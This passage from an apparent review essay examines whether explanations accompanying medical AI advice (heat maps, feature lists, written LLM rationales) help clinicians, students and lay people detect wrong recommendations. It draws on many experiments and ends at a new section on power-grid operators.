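Without any recommendation, the prescribers averaged 0.357. With wrong advice and a feature explanation, they averaged 0.262, the only result that differed significantly from the baseline. The study shows that listing features did not protect them from wrong advice, but not that it made the advice more harmful. With wrong advice and no explanation, they averaged 0.298, and the gap between 0.298 and 0.262 is smaller than the margin of error on either figure.

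When the advice was wrong, clinicians scored best with the prescribing rules, but the difference could be due to chance. Rules might still help more than a list of influential features, because a psychiatrist can check a rule about insomnia against knowledge of the drug and the patient's sleep. With a feature list, they can only check that the items appear in the record.

Correct advice did not help much either, raising the average score only to 0.384, which was not significantly above the baseline. A prescriber who followed every recommendation would have scored 0.667. Jacobs and colleagues told participants that each recommendation came from a different model, to stop them from forming a general view of the system's accuracy. This kept the scenarios independent, but participants could not learn how much to trust the advice, whereas staff who use one product for months might.

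Intensive-care doctors also appear to be influenced by AI advice but not by the explanation that comes with it. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) asked 86 of them to prescribe fluid and a vasopressor (a drug that raises blood pressure) for patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. When doctors saw an AI recommendation, their fluid doses differed by an average of 90 millilitres an hour from those their colleagues prescribed for the same patients without advice. When the recommendation came with a list of the most important features, the average difference was 85 millilitres an hour. The difference in vasopressor doses was the same with or without the explanation.

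There is no agreed correct dose for these patients, so the study measured how much the AI's advice changed doctors' doses, not whether the doses were wrong. Some doctors commented that the features listed in the explanation did not seem physiologically plausible, yet advice with the features moved doses about as far as advice without them. Doctors took 83 seconds per case with the explanation and 79 without it, a difference that could easily be chance, so they cannot have spent long studying it. They rated its usefulness at about 2 out of 5, and their ratings did not predict how closely they followed the advice.

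The same team then studied what doctors look at in a hospital simulation suite. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024), 19 intensive-care doctors wore eye-tracking glasses while they assessed a mannequin, read its monitor and chart, and told a nurse (played by a researcher) which doses to give. A screen then showed an AI recommendation with four kinds of explanation at once, and the doctors could change their doses. Some of the recommendations were deliberately unsafe.

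The doctors noticed the unsafe advice, in that their eyes settled on the AI screen an average of 962 times, compared with 704 for safe advice. But most of the extra attention went to the recommendation itself. The average for each explanation rose only from 75 to 94, and the study had too few participants to establish whether that rise was real. This makes sense if doctors compare the recommended dose with the one they have just chosen, because a large gap is enough to make them suspicious without an explanation.

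Suspicion did not always keep the doctors from following unsafe advice. Their final vasopressor doses were much further from the unsafe recommendations than from the safe ones (0.30 against 0.04 micrograms per kilogram per minute), but their fluid doses were about as far from the unsafe recommendations as from the safe ones (155 and 171 millilitres an hour). These distances depend partly on how extreme each unsafe recommendation was. Every doctor saw all four explanations, so the study cannot show whether they would have done worse without any.

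### Written rationales and heat maps compared

Written rationales may be dangerous partly because they resemble a colleague's note. In *Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024), 85 doctors and medical students who had some training in reading chest X-rays, but were not specialist radiologists, each reviewed 80 X-rays. Each X-ray came with one finding suggested by an AI system, such as pneumonia, and participants stated whether it was present. The AI was right 70% of the time. Twenty images had no explanation, 20 had a Grad-CAM heat map, 20 a written rationale and 20 both. Participants believed they were using four different systems, but the same image model made all the predictions.

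Three radiologists had rated the explanations on a seven-point scale for how much of their content was clinically correct. Clinical correctness is different from faithfulness and from whether the AI had the right diagnosis. An explanation might accurately describe a hazy patch at the base of the lung and then attribute it to the wrong disease. With these ratings, Kayser and colleagues could distinguish wrong advice with a poor explanation, which might alert a doctor to the error, from wrong advice with a good explanation, which might hide it.

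Across all cases, the four formats did not differ significantly. But when the AI was wrong, participants were 6.2 percentage points less accurate with the written rationale alone than with the heat map alone, and 7.3 points less accurate than with both. When the rationale for the wrong advice was relatively correct, they were 10.1 points more likely to agree with the AI than when they had no explanation.

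That last result is troubling because even careful readers can be misled. A doctor might compare the text with the X-ray, find the hazy patch in the exact location the text describes, and accept a diagnosis that is wrong. The model in this experiment produced its diagnosis first and then generated text to match, in a style learned from real radiology reports, so a wrong diagnosis came with the same professional phrasing as a right one.

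Written rationales had one advantage, which appeared when the AI was right but its explanation was poor. In those cases, participants did about 6 points better with text alone than with a heat map or with both. The simplest reading of both results is that text made people agree with the AI more often. They accepted its finding 67.3% of the time with a rationale alone and 63.8%, on average, in the other conditions.

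Combining text with a heat map produced the most encouraging result. On cases where the explanation's quality matched the advice's (good explanations for right answers, poor ones for wrong answers), the combination beat no explanation by 6.3 points and each single format by at least 4.5. Participants could apparently use the two together to judge whether the AI was right. But clinicians cannot know which cases are of this kind. The researchers knew only because three radiologists had already rated everything. When the quality of explanation and advice did not match, heat maps lowered accuracy by 4.9 points.

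On average, the participants ranked the written rationale first of the four formats and the heat map last, below no explanation. They also estimated that the system with heat maps was 17% less accurate than the one with text, although the two were equally accurate. A hospital that bought software based on such a survey could end up with the format that makes errors hardest to notice.

### How explanations can raise accuracy without exposing errors

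Overall accuracy is easy to misread as evidence that people are catching mistakes. Suppose an AI system answers a yes-or-no question and is right in a share p of cases. If clinicians accept a share A of its right answers and reject a share R of its wrong ones, then

accuracy = p × A + (1 − p) × R

If an explanation makes clinicians agree with the AI more often by an amount d, whether or not its advice is right, then A rises by d, R falls by d, and accuracy changes by (2p − 1) × d. For example, if the AI is right 80% of the time and clinicians agree 10 percentage points more often, their accuracy rises by 6 points, even though the share of the AI's errors they catch falls by 10 points.

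*When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) concludes from the clinical evidence that nearly all types of explanation influence how much weight clinicians give to AI advice but do not necessarily help them separate good advice from bad. Outside medicine, *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) found that written rationales made people judging used-car prices more likely to follow the AI's advice, whether or not it was right.

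Some studies cannot show whether explanations help clinicians notice wrong advice. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* showed participants only correct advice, so anything that increased their agreement with the AI also increased their accuracy.

### The radiologists who did better with step-by-step rationales

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest result in favour of explanations. In the study, 101 US radiologists typed in diagnoses for 20 cases from an image quiz in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, each with a short description and one or two scans. A control group worked alone. The others received output from GPT-4, an LLM since replaced by much stronger models, in one of three formats: a diagnosis with little or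 no reasoning, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or a step-by-step rationale leading to one diagnosis.

| | Plain diagnosis | List of five | Step-by-step rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's (first) diagnosis was right | 75% | 65% | 80% |
| Radiologists' gain over no AI, in points | 5.0 | 2.5 | 12.2 |
| Followed a right diagnosis | 81.2–90.1% | 75.0–87.7% | 90.8–94.0% |
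| Followed a wrong diagnosis | 25.0–30.6% | 63.3–80.0% | 30.4% |

The ranges show how the figure varied depending on whether the explanation was correct. The rationale group has only one figure because every wrong diagnosis in that group came with an incorrect explanation.

The gain of 12.2 points is large, and the lower end of its confidence interval is 5.3, but it combines the effects of the AI's diagnosis and the explanation. The diagnosis alone produced a gain of 5.0 points, so the step-by-step format added 7.2, with a wide confidence interval of 0.3 to 14.2.

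Part of the 7.2 points must come from better advice. Asking an LLM to reason step by step often improves its answers, and here the LLM diagnosed 16 of the 20 cases correctly, compared with 15 in the plain format. Each case is worth 5 points, and the radiologists followed roughly nine in ten correct diagnoses, so the additional case could account for as much as 4.5 of the 7.2 points. The true figure is probably lower, because some radiologists would have solved the case without the correct advice.

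Spitzer and colleagues tried to remove this advantage statistically. After they adjusted for whether the AI's diagnosis and explanation were correct, the odds of a correct diagnosis were still about 1.7 times as high with the rationale as with the plain format. They also analysed only the cases where all three formats were equally right or equally wrong. Radiologists scored 94.0% on these cases with the rationale, 95.8% with the list and 89.6% with the plain diagnosis, and the rationale had no significant effect. They note that this restriction excludes the cases in which the AI's help mattered most. The high scores also suggest that the AI was right in nearly all of the remaining cases, which makes them a poor test of error detection.

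Another adjustment, for how long the radiologists took and how long the AI's output and their own answers were, reduced the rationale's advantage over the plain diagnosis to 2.5 points. That may overcorrect, because longer text and longer thought are part of what a step-by-step rationale provides. The rationale probably helped, but by less than 7 points.

Explained reasoning helped physicians identify and correct the LLM's mistakes, as the paper's abstract claims, but only in comparison with the list of five. The radiologists followed wrong advice about 30% of the time with the rationale and between 25% and 31% of the time with the plain diagnosis. The rationale helped more than the plain diagnosis when the AI was right, especially if its explanation contained mistakes. In those cases, 94.0% followed the correct diagnosis after reading a full rationale and 81.2% after the plain format. All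 of these results rest on few errors, since the rationale group saw only four wrong diagnoses.

The list of five did surprisingly badly. Doctors routinely draw up such lists to avoid settling on one idea too soon, yet most radiologists followed the first entry when it was wrong. In three of those seven cases, the right answer was second on the list. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of named options gives doctors a false sense that it is complete, so they stop looking for others. This might explain why the radiologists did not look beyond the list, but not why they preferred the first entry to the second.

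Some of these radiologists may not have been following the AI at all, because a hard case can lead a person and a machine to the same mistake independently. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a 2026 randomised simulation study, gives a rough idea of how often this happens. When physicians could see a wrong AI suggestion, their diagnosis matched it in 29 of 51 consultations (56.9%). When the software hid its wrong suggestion, their diagnosis still matched it in 19 of 47 (40.4%). The difference was not statistically significant. Rates of "following" wrong advice therefore overstate the AI's influence unless they are compared with rates among people who never saw the advice.

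### The dermatologists who looked twice

Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, tested a more specialised kind of explanation. Their system distinguishes melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless moles. It names a visual characteristic that dermatologists use to tell the two apart and outlines where it appears on the lesion. The researchers trained the system on dermatologists' written explanations, so its users already knew the vocabulary.

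Each of 76 dermatologists diagnosed 16 images, half of them melanomas, while seeing only the AI's diagnosis. At least two weeks later, they diagnosed the same images with the AI's explanation as well. Their balanced accuracy, the average of the share of melanomas and the share of moles they identified correctly, rose from 79.9% to 82.7%. The increase was statistically significant but amounts to less than half an additional correct diagnosis per person. Thirty-four dermatologists improved, 22 stayed the same and 20 got worse. With only 16 images each, some scores would rise and others fall by chance, so the explanations did not necessarily harm those 20.

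A more serious difficulty is that the dermatologists always saw the explanations in the second round. No group repeated the task without them, so nobody knows how much the dermatologists would have improved just by seeing the images again. Chanda and colleagues respond that physicians are poor at recognising medical images they have seen before, and that they did not tell participants the images were the same. This addresses memory, but not practice at the task or the possibility, which the researchers acknowledge, that people took more care the second time. Among the 25 dermatologists tested on site with better eye-tracking equipment, the rise from 84.0% to 86.3% was not significant.

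The gain also combines cases in which the AI was right with cases in which it was wrong. It may have come from dermatologists agreeing with the AI more often. In the 753 diagnoses that the researchers analysed for eye movements, the dermatologists disagreed with the AI 109 times when they saw only its diagnosis and 95 times when they also saw the explanation. The system's balanced accuracy on its own test images was 86.5%, higher than the dermatologists' average, so agreeing with it more often would by itself have raised their scores.

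They made about 38% more fixations (pauses of the eye on one spot) when they disagreed with the AI's diagnosis than when they agreed, and the increase was almost the same with explanations, at 36%. When the AI was wrong, explanations made no significant difference to how much they looked. As with the intensive-care doctors, disagreeing with the AI seems to have made them look harder.

Kraft, Theissler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics*, report a larger benefit in a much smaller group. Eight professionals marked brief disruptions of sleep in overnight recordings, sometimes with help from an opaque model that showed only its results and sometimes with a transparent version that also displayed its confidence, decision threshold and feature attributions. When they scored a recording themselves and then used the AI as a check,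 their median performance on individual events was about 30% better with the transparent version than with the opaque one. This took longer, but seven of the eight were willing to adopt the system with minor changes or none.

This is close to how people would use such a tool, so the study is valuable despite its small size. However, the 30% figure measures the professionals against the same clinical standard the model was trained on, so moving towards the model's output would tend to improve their scores. The transparent version also added several things at once, and knowing that a prediction was uncertain may have helped more than the attributions did.

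Other small studies found smaller effects. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes a study of 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with an AI prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a heat map. The gain from adding the heat map was not statistically significant. *The Impact of AI Explanations on Clinicians' Trust and Diagnostic Accuracy* (Rezaeian, Asan and Bayrak, 2024) reports a study that gave 28 clinicians progressively more information about breast ultrasound images, starting with a bare label, then adding probabilities and then the tumour's estimated location. More explanation did not always make the clinicians more accurate.

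### Why the results differ

Format clearly matters, but an explanation's effect is hard to predict from how much information it contains. The radiologists' list and their step-by-step rationale were both about 200 words long but had very different effects. In an earlier study, Chanda and colleagues found no significant benefit when their system displayed every characteristic it detected, including those it was unsure of. They think showing only the characteristic the system was most confident about made the explanations easier to use and more likely to be correct. If so, the improvement came partly from showing less information.

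The task may matter more. In some tasks, the explanation directs clinicians to evidence they can judge for themselves. A dermatologist can look at the outlined part of a mole and decide whether the named characteristic is there, and a sleep scorer can inspect the marked stretch of the recording. But nothing in a patient's file shows a psychiatrist whether venlafaxine will work, and a list of features does not change that. This difference would fit most of the results. The Michigan experiment is an exception, because clinicians could see both the lungs and the misplaced colour, and many still made errors. No experiment has directly compared tasks where clinicians can check the explanation with tasks where they cannot.

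The favourable studies may have found a benefit simply because their AI was more accurate. The advice was right 67% of the time in the antidepressant experiment, 70% in *Fool Me Once?* and 80% in the radiologists' step-by-step group, while the melanoma system had a balanced accuracy of 86.5%. If explanations mainly increase agreement, then by the formula above they should do little for accuracy at the low end of this range and more at the high end. That is roughly what happened, but the pattern is suggestive at best because there are only a handful of studies and they differ in many other ways. A 2025 scoping review, *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine*, found that the correctness of the AI and the clinician's existing attitude towards it had more consistent effects than the other commonly studied factors, which included explainability.

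In the study by Spitzer and colleagues, GPT-4 alone outperformed every group of radiologists, including the group that read its rationales. When an AI is more accurate than the clinicians using it, explanations that encourage agreement improve average accuracy, but the patients whose cases the AI gets wrong are no better protected.

Almost all of these experiments used vignettes or stored images, so participants could not examine the patient, order another test or wait to see whether a treatment worked. Any of these could expose a wrong diagnosis that an explanation had made convincing. But participants also had few interruptions and faced no consequences, and knowing that they were being studied may have made them more careful than usual. Researchers also included far more AI errors than a hospital would tolerate, because they needed enough of them to measure how people respond. Where errors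 are rare, clinicians may have less reason to look for them. Staff who use the same tool every day might learn to recognise its typical mistakes or might stop reading its explanations altogether, but none of these experiments lasted long enough to show which.

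## Does expertise or training let people catch a bad explanation?

Many clinicians in the University of Michigan experiment did not notice when heat maps highlighted bones instead of lungs, perhaps because they did not know how to read the maps. If so, people who know more should do better, but that knowledge could be of medicine, of how AI systems fail, or of how one system's past advice turned out. Medical knowledge seems to help somewhat. The evidence that a general course in AI helps is much weaker, and experience with a system teaches operators little unless they find out about its errors.

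### Lay people and physicians judging skin

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest of these experiments, which compared 623 lay people, 320 medical students and 153 primary care physicians. This preprint gives the detailed figures. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026, and the lead author quoted the same main results for lay people, rounded to 13% and 21%, in *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department.

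Each participant judged 12 images with help from an image classifier. Everyone saw its diagnosis and a confidence figure. Depending on their group, they saw nothing else or also saw a Grad-CAM heat map, three similar images with the same diagnosis, or a written rationale from GPT-4V, an LLM that can read images. Some participants answered first, then saw the AI's output and could revise their answer. Others saw the output from the start, answered, and then reconsidered without it.

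After a short tutorial on the warning signs, the lay people judged whether each image showed melanoma or a harmless mole. The AI was right on 10 of the 12 images. Its help raised their average accuracy from 69.7% to 75.8%, almost entirely because they recognised more of the harmless moles. Their accuracy on melanomas rose by only 0.5 percentage points, which could easily be chance.

| Change in accuracy with AI help, in points | Lay people, overall | Lay people, AI right | Lay people, AI wrong | Physicians, overall |
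|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis and confidence only | +4.8 | +8.6 | −14.6 | +25.8 |
| Heat map | +5.5 | +9.5 | −15.3 | +21.6 |
| Similar images | +6.3 | +10.9 | −17.0 | +21.0 |
| Written rationale | +7.7 | +13.4 | −21.1 | +17.7 |

Lay people gained the most from right advice and lost the most from wrong advice when it came with a written rationale. Neither effect differed significantly from that of the plain diagnosis, but the gap between the gain and the loss was significantly wider with the rationale, as would be expected if the text made people agree with the AI more often.

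Lay people were also bad at judging the written explanations. Three dermatologists had rated the explanations for correctness and usefulness. When the AI was right but its explanation was poor, lay people gained about 11 points more from a written rationale than from a heat map. When the AI was wrong, the rationale weakened the link between their confidence and their accuracy.

One of the images shows why careful reading did not protect them. The classifier had labelled an irregular but harmless mole as melanoma. The rationale was that one half of the mole did not match the other, a standard warning sign. A lay person who checked this against the picture would probably have found it accurate. To reject the diagnosis, they would have needed to know that some harmless moles are asymmetric too.

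Xu and colleagues found that the rationales rarely contained invented signs but often relied on ambiguous ones. This is partly because they gave GPT-4V the classifier's diagnosis, right or wrong, and told it to list only the reasons for that diagnosis. A tool that also had to list the evidence against the diagnosis might mislead people less.

### Were the physicians resilient?

The physicians had a much harder task. They typed in up to three diagnoses from an image alone. Ten of the 12 images showed atopic dermatitis, pityriasis rosea, Lyme disease or a lymphoma of the skin, and the AI was right about 79% of the time. With its help, their first diagnosis was correct in 33.0% of cases, up from 11.5%. When the AI was wrong, their accuracy changed by no more than 2.1 points in any format.

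Xu and colleagues conclude that physicians are resilient to the AI's errors. *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, an MIT News article by Zewe, reports the lead author's explanation: clinicians form their own view first and compare the AI's answer with what they have learned, which lets them notice bad reasoning. This is plausible in general, but it does not fit these physicians well, because the diagnosis they had in mind was wrong nearly nine times in ten.

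Such low unaided accuracy also limits how far wrong advice can reduce it. If the images the AI misdiagnosed were typical, wrong advice could have lowered physicians' accuracy by at most about 11.5 points, compared with about 70 for lay people. A physician who switches from one wrong diagnosis to the AI's different wrong diagnosis has also followed bad advice, but their accuracy stays the same. A better measure would be how often physicians switched to the AI's diagnosis when it was wrong.

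The physicians also weren't especially good at recognising correct advice. If wrong advice left their accuracy unchanged, the figures imply that when the AI offered a correct diagnosis, they put it first in only about 38% of cases and included it among their three diagnoses in about 70%. They may have been cautious about the AI in general rather than able to tell good advice from bad. Physicians who discount everything the AI suggests will resist its errors but lose much of its help.

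The written rationale helped physicians least, whereas it helped lay people most. Zewe's article reports that clinicians did best with the prediction alone, but its 8.1-point lead over the rationale was not statistically significant. The rationale did seem to help physicians judge their own accuracy. Their confidence matched their accuracy more closely with it than without AI (a correlation of 0.49 against 0.08), and its advantage over the other formats remained when the AI was wrong. This may matter in practice even if the rationale does not improve the diagnosis, because a doctor who knows when they are unsure can refer the patient to a specialist.

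### What the medical students add

Medical students are a better comparison for the physicians than lay people are, because they judged the same kind of cases. Xu and colleagues labelled participants "deferential" if they answered correctly only on images that the AI also got right. After adjustment for other differences, the share of deferential participants was 6.7 percentage points higher among students than among physicians. It was 7.3 percentage points lower among participants who considered themselves more knowledgeable about skin disease. Both differences were statistically significant.

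This supports the view that field knowledge helps, but the measure doesn't separate deferring to the AI from not knowing the diagnosis. A physician who ignored the AI and had an 11.5% chance of being right on each image would miss both of the images the AI got wrong 78% of the time, and would then be counted as deferential. Students may have followed the AI more often, or they may have known less dermatology. The patient is no better off in either case, but someone designing a course would need to know which it was.

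The same problem affects the study's finding that deferential people had been less accurate before they saw the AI's advice (among lay people, 65.8% against 72.5%). Some of that gap follows from how deference was defined, since weaker participants are more likely to miss the images that the AI also misses. It is still reasonable to worry that the people who most need help with a diagnosis have the least knowledge to check it.

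Columbia DBMI's article describes physicians' resilience as scaling directly with clinical experience, but the preprint's figures are less consistent. Participants with 10 to 20 years of experience were 16 points less likely to be deferential than those with one to three years, but neither those with 5 to 10 years nor those with more than 20 differed significantly from that group.

A general habit of checking one's first answer may also matter. Participants solved a few short puzzles with an obvious but wrong answer, such as how long mould that doubles daily takes to cover half a loaf. Among physicians and students, each additional point on this test was associated with a 4.4-point lower chance of being deferential. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that two people with the same medical knowledge may not apply it equally carefully.

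### Seeing the AI's answer first

A physician can check the AI's answer against their medical knowledge only if they do so before accepting it. Xu and colleagues therefore recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's. The idea is sensible, but their evidence for it is weak.

Final accuracy differed between the two orders by half a point for lay people and 2 points for physicians, and neither difference was significant. The share of deferential participants was higher when they saw the AI first, by an average of 8.4 points among lay people and by 19 points among physicians who saw a written rationale. But after adjustment the physicians' increase fell to 12.1 points, with a confidence interval that included zero, and none of the increases among lay people was significant either.

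The preprint nevertheless calls this "clear evidence" for having people answer first. The published abstract, listed by Stanford University, concludes only that presenting the AI's diagnosis first "may lead to stronger anchoring bias". Columbia DBMI reports the effect on clinicians without that qualification. The experiment divided 153 physicians among eight combinations of format and order, which left too few in each group to settle the question.

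### Wrong advice for novices and specialists

In *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) randomised 111 novice medical students to receive correct explanations, misleading ones or none. The students answered 25 multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, according to *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence*.

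Misleading explanations made the students significantly less accurate, while correct ones gave no significant improvement. Someone able to judge the explanations would have learned from the correct ones and rejected the misleading ones, but on average the students did neither. Both kinds made them more confident. EndoAI (2026) reports average confidence, on a three-point scale, of 1.42 without explanations, 1.90 with correct ones and 1.92 with misleading ones. Students with correct explanations were more confident when they were right than when they were wrong. Students with misleading explanations were about equally confident either way, so they could not have used their confidence to detect mistakes.

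The trial showed how vulnerable novices are, but it included no experienced doctors, so it can't show how much expertise would help. A 2023 mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues compared radiologists with different levels of experience. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) appraises it in detail, along with eight other studies. The researchers asked 27 radiologists to assign mammograms to standard cancer-risk categories, with suggestions from a supposed AI system. The system gave no explanations, and some of its suggestions were deliberately wrong.

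| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made hardly any difference when the suggestions were right. When they were wrong, the very experienced radiologists were more than twice as accurate as the inexperienced ones, but they still chose the wrong category more often than not. This is the clearest sign that field knowledge protects people, but only to a limited extent.

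The fall in accuracy may overstate the AI's influence, because the two columns refer to different mammograms and nobody read either set without AI suggestions. Sánchez treats findings from such simulated reading experiments as a signal, not a demonstration. Radiologists in the experiment by Spitzer and colleagues followed wrong advice far less often, about 30% of the time when it came with a step-by-step rationale, but they had a short case description as well as scans.

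Less expert readers also gain the most when the advice is right. *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* found that physicians who were not specialists in the task benefited considerably from AI advice with an annotation on the image. But all the advice in the study was correct, so it cannot show whether the annotation helped participants judge the advice or merely accept it. In a hospital, average performance may well improve most among the staff who are least able to catch the remaining errors.

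### Training in how AI goes wrong

If doctors cannot catch bad advice with medical knowledge alone, hospitals could teach them about AI. Qazi and colleagues tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on what LLMs can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate an LLM's output critically (*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*).

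Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult conventional medical references and recommendations from GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. Half the physicians received recommendations without errors, while the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Physicians could choose whether to use the LLM, and about 70% in each group consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician.

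Three assessors who did not know which group each physician was in scored the physician's list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. Physicians averaged 84.9% with error-free recommendations and 73.3% with the flawed set, an adjusted difference of 14.0 points. Their top diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with error-free recommendations and 76.1% with the flawed set, an adjusted difference of 18.3 points.

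Only half the cases contained errors, so the effect on those cases must have been larger than the average effect across all six. If the physicians did equally well on the three sound cases, the flawed advice lowered their scores by about 28 points on the other three. But they did not follow it blindly, since on the same assumption their top diagnosis was still correct in roughly 62% of the cases with planted errors.

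Physicians in the trial were still susceptible to AI errors after 20 hours of training. The training may have helped, but every participant took it, so the trial had no untrained group that might have done worse. It also had no group working without AI. Part of the gap between the two groups could therefore come from missing help, because a physician who spotted every planted error and ignored the advice would have lacked the help that the other group received. That part may be small, since Sánchez describes an earlier trial in which physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it 74%.

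*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites other work suggesting that LLM support may bring larger benefits when doctors also receive AI-literacy training. However, average performance could improve because trained doctors use correct advice more effectively, even if they don't catch more of the errors.

General training can teach physicians that an LLM sounds equally sure when it is right and when it is wrong, but not which of today's six cases contains the error. Physicians can respond by trusting the system less in every case. Explanations seem to have the opposite effect. If the AI is usually right, physicians who trust it less catch more of its errors but are less accurate overall.

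Training people to catch bad AI explanations would probably have to build their knowledge of the subject as well as their scepticism. Sánchez notes that doctors' diagnostic errors come from gaps in knowledge about as much as from biased thinking, and that courses aimed only at correcting bias have had inconsistent results. A physician who doubts an AI's diagnosis of a rash still needs to know what else the rash could be.

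Asking people to judge the AI is not enough either. In *Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems*, physicians read patients' histories and AI-generated lists of possible diagnoses. One group also had to consider how far they trusted the AI. That group diagnosed no more accurately than the other, and their estimates of the AI's accuracy were about 30% too high. A possible reason, given in the paper's discussion, is that the study gave them nothing to help them recognise that they were too trusting.

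Warnings can work when people are able to check the answer themselves. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* describes an experiment in which 175 university students pretended to be clinicians and classified tissue samples for an invented disease. Each sample contained dark and light cells, with one colour more common than the other. Depending on their group, students were told that the AI was wrong 20% of the time, that it was right 80% of the time, or nothing about its accuracy. The study concludes that a warning about AI error reduces how much of the AI's bias people adopt. But the students could check the AI's answer by looking at the colours, whereas a physician who looks again at an ambiguous X-ray may still not know whether the AI is right.

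### Do data scientists read explanations correctly?

For *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur and colleagues watched 11 data scientists use explanation tools, including SHAP, and surveyed 197 more. Despite their training in statistics and programming, the data scientists trusted the tools too much and misused them, and few could accurately describe what the charts showed.

The participants build models for a living, so the result is discouraging for any plan in which a hospital's data team simply looks over the explanations. The study did not compare data scientists with clinicians, so data scientists may still be better at catching bad explanations. They can also rerun the model on altered inputs, but they will only think to do this if they know the chart could be misleading.

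Written rationales may be harder to teach about, since anyone can read them and people may not feel they need instruction. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* argues that step-by-step text encourages people to treat the system as a thinker with superior knowledge, and that courses on AI should explicitly warn against taking such text as an account of how the model reached its answer. The paper does not test such a course. A clinician who learned this lesson would know that a convincing rationale is not evidence of a sound process, but could still be unable to tell a good rationale from a bad one.

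Tests of AI literacy are also a poor substitute for testing whether people can catch wrong explanations. *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence* describes research by Xin and colleagues in which greater use of AI was associated with higher AI literacy later, and higher AI literacy with higher critical-thinking scores. The commentary contrasts this with Teng's trial, where correct explanations did not help and misleading ones did harm. The findings are compatible, because a student can do well on a general test of critical thinking and still believe a false statement about a disease they have not studied.

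### Learning from the system's results

People judge most machines by their record. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* gives the example of a washing machine that always finishes later than its predicted time. Its owner soon learns to ignore the prediction without knowing how the machine works. In the same way, an operator might learn which of an AI system's recommendations to doubt.

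Unlike the owner of the washing machine, who finds out the true finishing time after every load, an emergency physician often never learns whether the AI was right. If a patient with suspected pneumonia recovers after taking antibiotics, the diagnosis may have been correct, or the patient may have had a viral infection that cleared up by itself. If the physician sends a patient home because the software found nothing, and the patient later goes to another hospital, the physician may never learn of the error.

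Operators would learn slowly even with complete feedback, because a good system makes few errors. Suppose a chest X-ray tool is wrong in 5% of cases, and its heat map looks odd in 30% of the wrong cases and 10% of the right ones. Over 1,000 X-rays, a physician would see 110 odd maps, 15 of them with wrong answers.

| | AI wrong | AI right | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odd heat map | 15 | 95 | 13.6% |
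| Normal heat map | 35 | 855 | 3.9% |

An odd map is a useful warning here because errors are more than three times as likely when the map is odd. But about 86% of the odd maps the physician sees will come without an error, and a physician who has checked only the first 100 X-rays may have seen just one or two that came with one. That physician would naturally conclude that odd maps can be ignored. These numbers are invented, but the problem arises whenever errors are rare and the warning sign is imperfect.

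People can also fail to learn when the feedback is clear. Viñas, Blanco and Matute (*PLOS Digital Health*, 2026) studied 223 physicians and found that they kept following an AI's wrong classifications even though the patients' outcomes contradicted them. This seriously challenges the idea that experience alone will correct overreliance. Clinicians might still learn from a system's record, especially over months of use or if someone pointed out the pattern of errors.

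Experience with an AI can teach people to repeat its errors as well as to spot them. Vicente and Matute, who devised the tissue-sample task that the students later performed, found that people who had worked with a biased AI kept making its errors after the researchers took it away. The participants were not doctors and the disease was fictitious, so experienced pathologists might not pick up an AI's errors as easily.

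A whole hospital can also use a weak system routinely without discovering that it is weak. Sánchez discusses a sepsis warning model already in clinical use that scored only 0.63 when outside researchers tested it, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Clinicians could recognise an individual alarm that made no sense for their patient, but they did not detect the model's poor overall performance. Detecting that requires collecting the model's predictions and comparing them with what happened to the patients.

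Long use of an AI tool could even weaken the expertise people need to check it. Sánchez describes a study of colonoscopies done without AI. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of these procedures before their clinics adopted AI and in 22.4% afterwards. The study compared two periods, not randomised groups, so differences in patients or workload may account for some of the fall.

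## What can operators check in power grids, air traffic control and other infrastructure?

A grid dispatcher, unlike an emergency physician, can often test a recommended action on a model of the system before carrying it out. This can catch bad advice even if nobody in the control room understands the AI that produced it. But it works only where engineers already have a good physical model of what the advice concerns, and much of the AI now entering control rooms deals with things that lack one.

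### How control-room work differs from diagnosis

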